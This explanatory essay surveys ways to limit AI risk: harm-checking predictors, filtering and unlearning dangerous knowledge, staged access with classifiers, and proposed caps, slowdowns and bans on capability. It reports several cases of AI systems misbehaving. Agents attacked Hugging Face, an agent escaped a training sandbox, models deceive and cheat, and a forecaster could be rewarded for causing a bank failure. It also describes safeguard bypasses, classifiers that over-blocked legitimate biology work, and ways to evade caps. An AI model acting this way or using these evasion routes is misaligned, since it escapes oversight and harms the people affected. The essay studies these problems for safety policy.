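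Before releasing one of the predictor's answers, the program around it uses the predictor to estimate how much the release would raise the risk of a specified harm. The program measures this increase in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance that the harm happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If an answer would raise the risk from one in a million to one in 10,000, the log-odds would go up by about 4.6. With a limit of 2.3, which allows roughly a tenfold increase in a small risk, the program would withhold the answer.

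This check would fail if the predictor understated the dangers of its own answers. Bengio and colleagues argue that training is unlikely to produce such a predictor by accident. To do serious harm, it would have to underestimate the danger in a coordinated way across many questions, and nothing in its training rewards that pattern. If a disaster required 20 separate underestimates, each with an independent 10% chance, the probability of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. The actual proof is more general, but it also assumes that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with.

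The proof covers harm from hidden goals but not from honest mistakes made through ignorance. It compares the predictor with the best estimate that the available data support. In Großmann's example, protein research becomes dangerous when a new pathogen appears, and an honest predictor would have rated the work safe beforehand. The design is therefore a possible answer to part of premise 2, but it does not address premise 1. The safety check needs good forecasts of harm, so it is least reliable for the consequences that are hardest to foresee.

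One objection to such systems is that predictions can change what they predict. Suppose a bank has a 2% chance of failing this week if nobody worries about it, but a public forecast of failure would make customers withdraw their money and raise the chance to 99.9%. Both "2%" and "99.9%" would be accurate forecasts, but their expected Brier scores, *p*(1 − *p*), would be about 0.02 and 0.001, and lower is better. A system that learned from the accuracy of its published forecasts would therefore score better by forecasting failure and so causing the bank to fail.

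Disinterested training removes this incentive because the predictor never gets a reward for how its published forecasts turn out, but it doesn't determine which of the two accurate forecasts the predictor will give. Users could ask what would happen if nobody saw the forecast, or have the surrounding program compare the effects of publishing each one. Keeping the training disinterested may be harder. Bengio and colleagues rule out choosing future predictors by the results of earlier ones, but a company makes that kind of choice when it keeps whichever version its customers like best.

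The other main objection is that people will turn predictors into agents, which takes very little work. A short program can list 100 possible actions, use the predictor to find the one most likely to achieve a goal, carry it out and start again. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees don't prevent such use. They would put any goal-seeking into separate code that people can inspect, and use the predictor to check each action for danger. This is safer than having the goals hidden inside a neural network, but the safety still depends on whoever writes the code.

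The writer Gwern Branwen made a broader case against "tool AI" in the 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Besides pointing to commercial pressure towards agents, Branwen argued that agents learn better because they can choose which data to collect and which calculations to run. Suppose a researcher wants to know at which of 1,000 temperature settings a material starts to melt. If the researcher chooses each test after seeing the last result, each test can halve the range, and about 10 are enough. If all the tests must be fixed in advance, the researcher needs nearly 1,000 to be sure of the exact setting. A predictor that learns only from a fixed set of data has the same disadvantage as a researcher who must fix the tests in advance, unless people choose good experiments for it.

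That drawback may be acceptable in fields where people already have plenty of data. But a predictor can be dangerous even when it isn't part of an agent. If it can accurately predict which change to a virus would make it spread faster, a person can make that change, and the proof by Bengio and colleagues doesn't cover deliberate misuse.

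## Removing dangerous knowledge and restricting access

Limits on how an AI system plans and acts don't stop people from misusing the knowledge it contains, so developers also restrict that knowledge or who can use the system. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, try to remove the knowledge from a trained model, or keep the model intact and give only certain users access to its full abilities. All of these methods require someone to decide beforehand which knowledge is dangerous.

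### Filtering the training data

A language model gets most of its factual knowledge from pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when developers remove one dangerous subject from that text. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens. A program flagged every document that contained at least two terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter deleted everything flagged, which was 8.42% of the pretraining documents. In a milder version, a small AI model reviewed the documents flagged in the data for the last phase of training and put back those it judged harmless. This filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

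The researchers tested the models on multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless. They first had to repair the test, because a model could score 46% by always picking the longest of the four answers. When the models had to judge each answer without seeing the others, the filtered models did no better than chance. They showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

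Filtering matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and train further. To imitate an attacker, O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on about 300 million tokens of text on the subject that had been filtered out. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best post-training methods. The researchers accept that 300 million tokens is not a lot, and that an attacker who can train a model at all can probably train it for longer. They think the attacker may have more trouble finding good text on a dangerous subject.

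However, the filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them. They did well on questions that came with a passage containing the answer, so an agent that can search the web may recover some of what the filter removed. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person could use the same search tool without the model. Filtering therefore helps most with knowledge that is hard to find.

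Filtering training data also works better on knowledge than on behaviour. Other researchers found that removing toxic text sometimes makes a model easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect the difference arises because a model needs precise facts to explain a laboratory technique but not to be abusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also concludes that filtering seems more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Filtering might have made the agents that attacked Hugging Face worse at hacking, but it probably wouldn't have made them less willing to hack.

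Deleting whole documents is a crude method, because a harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences. Models can learn from short passages like these. GPT-2, an early language model, learned some French from phrases quoted in English documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) therefore removed individual tokens. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so they tested the method by removing medicine while trying to preserve biology. Their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. When they filtered whole documents instead, the figure was about 1/30. The token-filtered model scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse than normal in biology, and about the same as normal in other subjects.

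The effect was stronger in larger models, which is encouraging, but today's best models are far larger than any in these experiments. Developers also may not filter as carefully as the experimenters did. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and sensitive personal data from a new model's training text, and leaves "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" for later.

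### How long removal lasts

Developers can also try to remove knowledge from a trained model, which is called *unlearning*. One common method, RMU, trains the model further so that its internal activity becomes random on dangerous text but stays the same on other text. Unlearning costs much less than training a new model, but it tends to be shallow. O'Brien and colleagues found that a related method, circuit breaking, quickly stopped working when they trained the model on ordinary Wikipedia articles. A company that trained such a model on its own documents might undo the protection by accident.

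In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combined filtering with a kind of unlearning during pretraining. They filtered out medical documents, but after every 50 ordinary training steps they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of those documents. They then trained each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens of this training it needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. The table gives the results for models with about a billion parameters. The middle columns show how much worse each model was than an unfiltered one at predicting correct answers before the training on medical papers.

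| Method | Medicine | Biology | Other subjects | Tokens needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering documents | +1.27 | +0.44 | +0.03 | 0.10 million |
| Filtering tokens | +3.04 | +1.01 | +0.12 | 0.23 million |
| Filtering documents, then RMU | +4.69 | +1.13 | +0.16 | 0.15 million |
| Filtering documents, with suppression during pretraining | +4.09 | +0.59 | +0.16 | 2.09 million |

RMU did the most damage to medical knowledge but was almost as easy to undo as filtering alone, so a test given just after unlearning is a poor guide to how long the effect will last. Suppression during pretraining took about 20 times as much text to undo as filtering did, and this advantage grew with model size. It was also more selective, doing 0.14 points of damage to biology for each point of damage to medicine, compared with 0.35 for filtering documents.

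Even so, every method eventually failed. Two million tokens is about 16 novels' worth of text, and only 0.01% of the model's training text.

These figures don't necessarily contradict the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, because the two experiments measured different things. *Deep Ignorance* tested whether models could answer specialised questions. Glarou and Jaggi counted a protection as undone once the model could predict medical text as well as a small unfiltered model, which is a low bar because a small model doesn't know much medicine. Their suppressed model was still worse at medical questions than the filtered one when the extra training ended. Neither experiment shows how long removal would last in a much more capable model. For open-weight models it may have to last indefinitely, because nobody can recall downloaded copies.

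### One model with two levels of access

A company that keeps its model on its own computers can control who uses it. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected organisations that defend computer systems or run critical software. In June, it released a successor in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to anyone, and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, was available to approved users. Anthropic has kept this arrangement in later versions. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can now apply for access to Mythos.

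Fable's main safeguards are classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user was told. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a general way around the safeguards without finding one, although the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress in a short test. Anthropic said that it probably couldn't prevent all such methods, and that it aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people using them.

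Amazon researchers soon found a way past some of the safeguards, according to Digit.fyi. This led to US export controls, and Anthropic suspended both models. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Fable returned around the beginning of July with a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

Staged access limits what the general public can get from a model, but the model still has the dangerous ability. Someone who stole the model could run it without the classifiers, and an approved user could misuse it. Restricting one company's model also has little effect if other models can do the same things. Anthropic noted that several models, including two from other companies, could find the same software flaws that Fable had found for the Amazon researchers.

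The arrangement also doesn't change how the model behaves as an agent. Anthropic expects Fable and Mythos to be about equally well aligned because they are the same model. A classifier that screens for hacking and biology would not have stopped the Meta agent from posting its wrong answer on the company forum.

### The cost to honest users

The main difficulty for all these methods is that useful and harmful knowledge overlap. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the examples of live vaccines, which scientists can't make without growing the pathogen the vaccine protects against, and captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by studying toxic parts of snake venom. Großmann cites a mathematical result by Mattsson and colleagues that if an AI can't tell honest users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the honest users also helps the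 malicious ones.

Malicious requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier for detecting them will mostly block harmless ones. Suppose that one biology request in 100,000 is malicious, and that a classifier catches 99% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it will block about 10 malicious ones and 10,000 harmless ones. Whether the classifier is worth using depends on how much harm the 10 malicious requests could do and how much the other users lose by getting a weaker model's answer.

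Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked because it thought misuse could be catastrophic and didn't want to delay the model for everyone else. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports that researchers objected. An August update reduced the number of biology requests sent to a weaker model by about 85%, mostly by allowing questions about health and education. Fable still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists couldn't use it for much of their work. Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in a programme to give them access.

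Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests than its predecessor in early tests in November, and that Anthropic says its safeguards are just as strong. If so, better classifiers can block fewer honest users without letting more malicious requests through. But a company can count the harmless requests it blocks more easily than the harmful ones it misses.

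Removing knowledge from the model itself involves a similar compromise. Großmann cites work by Zhao and colleagues on unlearning, which found a trade-off between removing harmful abilities, avoiding needless refusals and keeping the model useful. Rathi and Radford found that the method of removal also affects refusals. They trained their models to refuse medical questions but answer ordinary ones. The model trained on data with whole documents removed refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. The model trained with individual tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as an unfiltered model did, with no noticeable increase in other refusals. However, models trained on filtered data had trouble distinguishing one branch of medicine from another, so a developer might find it difficult to allow questions about neurology but refuse those about infectious diseases.

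### Dangers that nobody has listed

Targeted removal works only if someone has foreseen the danger. A filter needs a list of terms or examples, unlearning needs a set of documents to forget, and a classifier needs rules about what to block. O'Brien and colleagues used an existing test to define dangerous biology, and they acknowledge that they didn't address how a developer should decide what counts as too dangerous.

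In Großmann's example of a pharmaceutical company's protein research, nobody could have listed the interaction as dangerous beforehand, because the pathogen that relied on a similar one didn't exist yet. If a share *q* of the expected harm comes from dangers missing from the list, even removing everything on it can reduce the expected harm by at most 1 − *q*. If *q* is 40%, the limit is 60%. Nobody knows the value of *q*, since estimating it would mean estimating the harm from dangers that nobody has thought of.

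Premise 1, the claim about short prediction horizons, is therefore a poor argument for targeted removal. Developers remove information about known pathogens because they can predict what someone might do with it, and removal works better when those predictions are more accurate. If the premise were true of every serious danger, developers wouldn't know what to remove.

A list of restrictions could name whole subjects instead of particular dangers. Fable blocks molecular design in general, so it would probably have passed the protein request to a weaker model even though nobody had foreseen the pathogen. Broad categories require less foresight, but they also block more useful work. Making exceptions for trusted users could let unforeseen dangers through again. Access programmes are meant to approve users such as a pharmaceutical company with honest intentions, and nobody in Großmann's example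 has bad intentions. A developer could keep widening the categories until they covered every subject, but that would be a cap on the system's general capability rather than a targeted restriction.

Großmann cites Glukhov and colleagues, who showed that people can also combine individually safe answers to obtain harmful information. Checking each answer separately can't prevent this. Checking combinations is much harder, because 100 answers form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three, and the checker would have to know which of them are dangerous. Anthropic keeps records of all use of Fable and Mythos for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests. These records may expose someone working towards a known danger, but they are much less useful when the answers come from several companies' models or when nobody yet knows that the combination is dangerous.

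A capable model may also infer information that developers left out of its training data. Großmann argues that a model with strong scientific knowledge could work out harmful applications even without explicit instructions. Anthropic found a related effect when it tested whether its models could predict how genetic changes would affect the outer shell of a virus used in gene therapy. The Mythos-class models did better than specialised protein models, although Anthropic hadn't explicitly trained them for the task. Developers can't easily decide which facts to withhold from a model if they don't know what it will be able to do.

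Targeted removal is still useful, just as a measles vaccine is worth having even though it doesn't protect against diseases that haven't appeared yet. Some of the worst dangers people fear from AI, such as help with biological weapons, are already on developers' lists. Großmann objects that people can't assume they will identify every catastrophic risk in advance, which is a good reason not to rely on the lists alone but doesn't justify leaving known dangers off them.

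Staged access has one advantage over data filtering when a new danger appears, because the company can change the rules for a model already in use. Less than a month after launching Fable 5, Anthropic brought the model back with a classifier for a weakness it had missed. If a new pathogen made certain protein research dangerous, the company could block further requests about that research in the same way, but it couldn't take back answers users already had.

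## Limits on how capable AI systems become

Removing dangerous knowledge from an AI system protects only against dangers that someone has already identified. Limiting the system's general capability can also reduce dangers that nobody has foreseen, because it holds back useful and dangerous abilities together. Unpredictable consequences are therefore a stronger reason for general limits than for targeted ones.

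A general limit can be a *cap*, which sets a level that no system may pass; a *slowdown*, which lets capability grow at a lower rate; or a *ban*, which forbids a type of system. In the autumn of 2026, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked for limits on their own industry, and two members of Congress proposed a ban.

### OpenAI's limits relative to people

On 30 November 2026, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They still call it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Downes (2026), in a commentary with the same title, quotes their two principles, that there should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each new capability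 threshold.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The company would base the first threshold on how well people can still keep track of a model's actions.

According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, OpenAI thinks limits may be necessary even for perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". Suppose an intent-aligned system, one that tries to do exactly what its users want, redesigns a country's power grid in a way that no engineer can follow. People would have lost control of the result, because nobody would notice a mistake in time to correct it.

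The statement gives no number. Constantin points out that it also names no one to enforce it and no penalty for companies that disobey. Downes calls it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. This is fair for now, since a limit without a number rules nothing out. But someone could make the monitoring condition precise. For example, testers could hide harmful steps in the records of an agent's work and measure what share the overseers find. If the required rate were 90%, and overseers found 95% with one model but only 60% with its successor, the successor would be over the limit.

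### Perplexity as a yardstick

OpenAI suggests measuring capability by *perplexity*, an idea from its chief scientist. Pachocki (2026) argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most techniques in modern AI draw on intelligence that models gain by learning to predict data. If so, how well a model predicts data would be a good measure of progress.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. Its log-perplexity is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a long text. Lower scores are better. Suppose the model gave the next three tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, and their average is 1.39. The perplexity is *e*^1.39, or 4, so the model was as uncertain on average as if it had four equally likely tokens to choose from.

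overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of Pachocki's figures. GPT-3.5 had a log-perplexity of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-4 typically gave the right token a probability of 40%, and the model at 0.76 gave it 47%. The gap looks small, but it adds up. Over a passage of 1,000 tokens, the better model gives the actual text a probability about 10⁶⁵ times higher.

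A limit on perplexity would be harder to evade in one respect than a limit on computing power. A company that finds a more efficient way to train can build a better model with the same computing power, but the improvement still appears in the perplexity score. A METR employee, speaking in a personal capacity, made this point in comments included in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the blog, also welcomes the measure but describes two flaws.

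Perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, reflects only the progress made in pretraining. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, but their perplexity hardly changed, because almost all of the progress came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason before answering. A ban on models that predicted text noticeably better than GPT-4 might well have allowed GPT-5.2.

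Scores from different companies' models are also hard to compare, partly because companies divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models give the same 1,000-character passage the same overall probability, with a negative logarithm of 250. If one model splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 200, their log-perplexities are 1.0 and 1.25. Dividing by the number of characters instead gives both models 0.25, but this doesn't remove differences caused by training data. Mowshowitz thinks comparisons within one company's models are enough to start with.

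Neither fix would let a regulator predict which abilities a model will have at a given score. Eliezer Yudkowsky said in response to OpenAI's graph that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which perplexity. A regulator therefore can't calculate a safe score in advance, but it could allow progress in small steps, such as 0.02 at a time, and examine what each new model can do before allowing the next. This works if no single step can take a model from harmless to catastrophic.

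### Slowing self-improvement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants a slowdown and gave two reasons in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first was that AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, which researchers call *recursive self-improvement*, and that this could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the attack on Hugging Face in July. He worries that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

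Amodei proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. He also proposed that companies in democratic countries agree, with their governments' help, on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and that those governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense, because studying the models of the time would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive and cheat, so researchers can learn from them, and he believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk.

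*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) sets out five principles for legislation. Three of them require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Another would limit the speed of self-improvement. For 60 to 90 days after developing a significantly more capable model, a company could not use it to improve future models, and a government agency could lengthen the wait (details quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The last principle would limit the pace of progress more generally by blocking models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security.

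### Bans and limits on computing power

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the strictest of the American proposals. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence. It would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules and could review models. The agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as ignoring shutdown commands, and the destruction of any superintelligence. Companies that broke the law could lose the right to exist, and individuals could go to prison for up to 20 years. The bill has little chance of passing the current Congress, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026).

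The bill's definition of superintelligence is unusually broad, covering any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone could easily modify to do so. The official summary doesn't specify which humans or how many tasks count, and on a literal reading some models already on sale might qualify. The definition also covers systems that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Testing this ability directly would mean taking the risk the law is meant to prevent, so the agency would have to infer it from safer tests.

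The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, is milder. Transformer's article *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) explains that the bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, longer than the 6 to 12 months in Amodei's warning.

Other proposals limit computing power, which regulators can measure before anyone knows what a model can do. Computing power is counted in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, wants to prevent the development of AGI. Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) explains how governments could do this. He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times the usual estimate for training GPT-4, and running a system at 10²⁰ FLOP per second.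 Controls built into the chips would help enforce both caps. Developers could still build tools below the caps that are intelligent and general but not autonomous, or autonomous but narrow.

Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI (2025) drafted a treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, with a much lower limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, about a twentieth of the estimate for GPT-4. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the limit and also forbid research that brings superintelligence closer. People could keep using existing AI systems that are safe.

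| Proposal | What it limits | Trigger | Enforcer | Condition for lifting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Capability relative to people | Each new threshold, starting with one based on monitoring | Not stated | Better safeguards and more capable people |
| Amodei, waiting period | Use of a new model to build its successors | A significantly more capable model | A government agency | 60 to 90 days pass, unless the agency extends the wait |
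| Amodei, pacing | Training and release of new models | A capability threshold without matching safeguards | The government | Safeguards catch up |
| Sanders and Casar, ban | Superintelligence | Broadly human-level ability, or the ability to disempower humanity | A new federal agency | None |
| Sanders and Casar, pause | Advanced AI development | The bill becomes law | The same agency | The agency has rules and a review process |
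| SAFE AI Act | Speed of capability growth | A government decision | A regulator in the Commerce Department | Another government decision |
| Aguirre | Computing power for training and running AI | 10²⁷ FLOP, or 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Governments, helped by controls in chips | An international agreement to raise the caps |
| Scher and colleagues | Computing power for training, and some research | 10²⁴ FLOP | A coalition of countries | AI development can continue without catastrophic risk |

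### Temporary and permanent limits

OpenAI's proposal comes closest to the argument from unpredictable consequences. It relies on premise 2, that nobody can foresee or check what a capable system will do, and it would apply even if alignment succeeded. But OpenAI says only that such a system "may" be beyond control, and it expects to loosen the limits. Its statement is a reason to keep AI within what humans can understand, however much that is, but OpenAI does not claim that alignment is impossible.

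Most of the other proposals rest on alignment being unsolved. Amodei believes that developers can build AI safely and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Scher and colleagues want to halt development because nobody yet knows how to align a superintelligence, and because of the dangers of misuse and war. A proof that alignment is impossible would undermine Amodei's plan, which depends on using the extra time to solve alignment.

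Only the Sanders bill contains a ban with no condition for lifting it, but not all of its supporters give reasons for a permanent one. A researcher at OpenAI told Sanders's office that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong". An engineer at Google DeepMind wanted a ban "for the foreseeable future". Both views justify waiting until the odds improve. Congress could repeal a permanent ban if that happened, but supporters of superintelligence would have to get a new law passed, whereas a pause would end when its condition was met.

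The reason for a limit also affects what it should allow. If the limit is meant to last until researchers solve alignment, it should leave them models worth studying. That exception is unnecessary if the limit is based on the view that alignment is impossible, but the limit then has to hold for as long as anyone could build the forbidden system.

Unpredictability doesn't show where to set a limit either. Nobody at Meta foresaw that the agent's wrong answer on a forum would expose company data, and that agent was far below any cap in the table. A cap reduces the damage a surprise can do, which is what premise 5 is about, but it doesn't make surprises rarer. To set a cap, a regulator has to estimate how much damage systems could do at each level of capability, and if premise 1 is true, those estimates are less reliable.

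### What could defeat a cap

Regulators like computing power as a measure because they can calculate it before training begins. Training a standard language model takes about 6*ND* FLOP, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters reaches the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP after about 2.4 trillion tokens. But two models with the same computing budget can differ greatly in capability, for example because one had better data or better training after pretraining.

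Better algorithms weaken a fixed cap on training compute every year. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance in language modelling had halved about every eight months. If the trend continued for four years, or six halvings, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would allow a model that would take 64 times as much computing power to train today.

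The problem is much worse for a permanent limit. If the trend continued for ten years, the compute needed would halve 15 times, and training that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today would take about 3 × 10¹⁹. A single Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can do that much in about 21 hours at a realistic rate of 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The trend probably wouldn't last that long, especially if governments restricted the research behind it. To slow it, Scher and colleagues would ban some research as well as large training runs. Governments would have to keep lowering a permanent cap or prevent people from discovering more efficient ways to train AI.

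Companies can also make a model more capable by using more computing power when it answers. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of problem 10% of the time, and a program can check its answers. With 22 independent attempts, it has a 90% chance of finding a correct solution. Charlie Snell and colleagues found in 2024 that, on mathematics problems within its reach, a small model using extra computing power in this way could outperform one 14 times larger. A cap on training doesn't limit this gain, and perplexity doesn't measure it, because a model's reasoning doesn't improve its perplexity score.

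Aguirre's second cap, on computing power per second, is meant to close this gap. It would allow roughly 100,000 H100 chips running at full speed. But someone would have to decide what counts as one system. The attack on Hugging Face showed that many agents can work together, so a company could run a large group of agents that each stay below the cap. The rule would have to add up the computing power of all agents that can communicate, and in an office with internet access that could be a very large number of agents.

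*Distillation* is another way around a training cap. A developer trains a small model on answers from a stronger one, which takes far less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples generated with its larger models to train a model with 32 billion parameters, which then beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. A regulator who counted only the computing power for this last step would miss most of the computing power used to produce the model. Because distillation mainly spreads abilities that a stronger model already has, it is a serious threat to a rule about who may have a dangerous ability, but less of a threat to a worldwide cap that stops anyone from building the stronger model.

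The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, prefers to limit the computing power that companies use for AI research and development. Lifland, one of its researchers, argues that this is more promising than blocking individual models that lack sufficient safeguards. The limit would slow the experiments that lead to better algorithms, and regulators wouldn't have to decide whether each model was safe. But companies could still find good ideas that take little computing power to test. The limit would also slow safety research unless the rules exempted it, and an exemption would give companies a reason to describe more of their work as safety research.

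### What verification can detect

Very large violations are the easiest to detect. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, so a data centre with 100,000 of them needs about 140 megawatts. Satellite images can show the buildings and cooling equipment, and electricity companies know where the power goes. But 1,000 chips need only 1.4 megawatts, and a developer could hide them in an ordinary data centre.

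A cluster of 1,000 H100 chips could break a low cap, such as 10²⁴ operations, in about a month. At 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second per chip, 16 H100s would need about five years to perform that many operations, and one would need about 79. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would therefore require countries to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and move it into a facility that inspectors can monitor. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because only a few companies can make advanced chips. Finding chips that people have already bought is much harder.

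Inspectors at a registered site have to find out what the chips are doing. Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that chips should occasionally store a snapshot of the model they are training. The developer would keep a record of the training, and inspectors would repeat parts of the calculation to check that the record and the snapshots agreed. Inspectors could examine a random sample of chips instead of every one. If 2% of the chips were doing forbidden work, a sample of 150 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The scheme can't detect forbidden chips in an undeclared building, so the treaty also relies on surprise inspections, national intelligence services and whistleblowers.

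Limits on research are harder to verify than limits on training. A new algorithm may begin as a few pages of mathematics and a test on a handful of chips. Inspectors can interview researchers and notice when leading experts stop publishing, but they can't prove that nobody is working on an idea. Stolen models are also a problem, since a thief can run a copy without training anything.

A company can evade a limit on perplexity by showing inspectors the wrong model. Evaluators with the same kind of access as employees are more likely to notice this, because they can see which models the staff use. Amodei considers this access the key to verifying any promise about pacing, and compares it to the access of supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

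Even these evaluators would have trouble judging the purpose of a piece of work, which matters for a waiting period. They could check the logs to see whether anyone had used a new model for research. But the model may help an engineer fix a program that both safety researchers and capability researchers rely on, and an evaluator would have to decide whether this counts as improving future models. A rule that kept the new model away from all research would be easier to check, but it would deprive safety researchers of the model they most need to study.

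### What companies had done by December 2026

OpenAI says that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Constantin reports the company as saying that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did not go on to cap its models' capabilities. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's published perplexity figures include an unreleased model that scores even better. OpenAI gave something up by publishing those figures, since competitors can see from them how far it has got.

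The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes several steps that Anthropic took. The company agreed in October to let METR assess its models and safety practices. It postponed the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and says it will wait longer if its safety work is not far enough along. During the delay it moved staff to security and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. It also postponed the full internal use of one advanced model and paused the general release of new ones. Finally, it promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model for research into more capable AI.

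Two weeks is far less than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends for everyone. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had earlier thought Amodei was offering to slow to 50, but now thinks 85 would be more accurate, and he believes the driver should stop.

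Häggström assumes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models will be enough to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would delay research by less than their total of 84 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model while they wait. If each new model makes research 25% faster than the last, 14 days of work with the old model would take 11.2 days with the new one. Each wait would then delay research by 2.8 days, and six waits would delay it by about 17 days.

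The AI Futures Project reached a similar result with a more detailed model. Lifland gives these median estimates of how much each measure would delay two milestones, assuming companies applied the waiting periods throughout rapid self-improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
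| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining would postpone dangerous capabilities by an estimated two or three days, because other research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks this is slightly too low, and stresses that the estimates for the longer waiting period are highly uncertain. The estimates describe events that nobody has seen before, so the comparison between measures is probably more reliable than the number of days. That comparison suggests that a short wait repeated with every model postpones dangerous capabilities more than one longer delay to a single training run.

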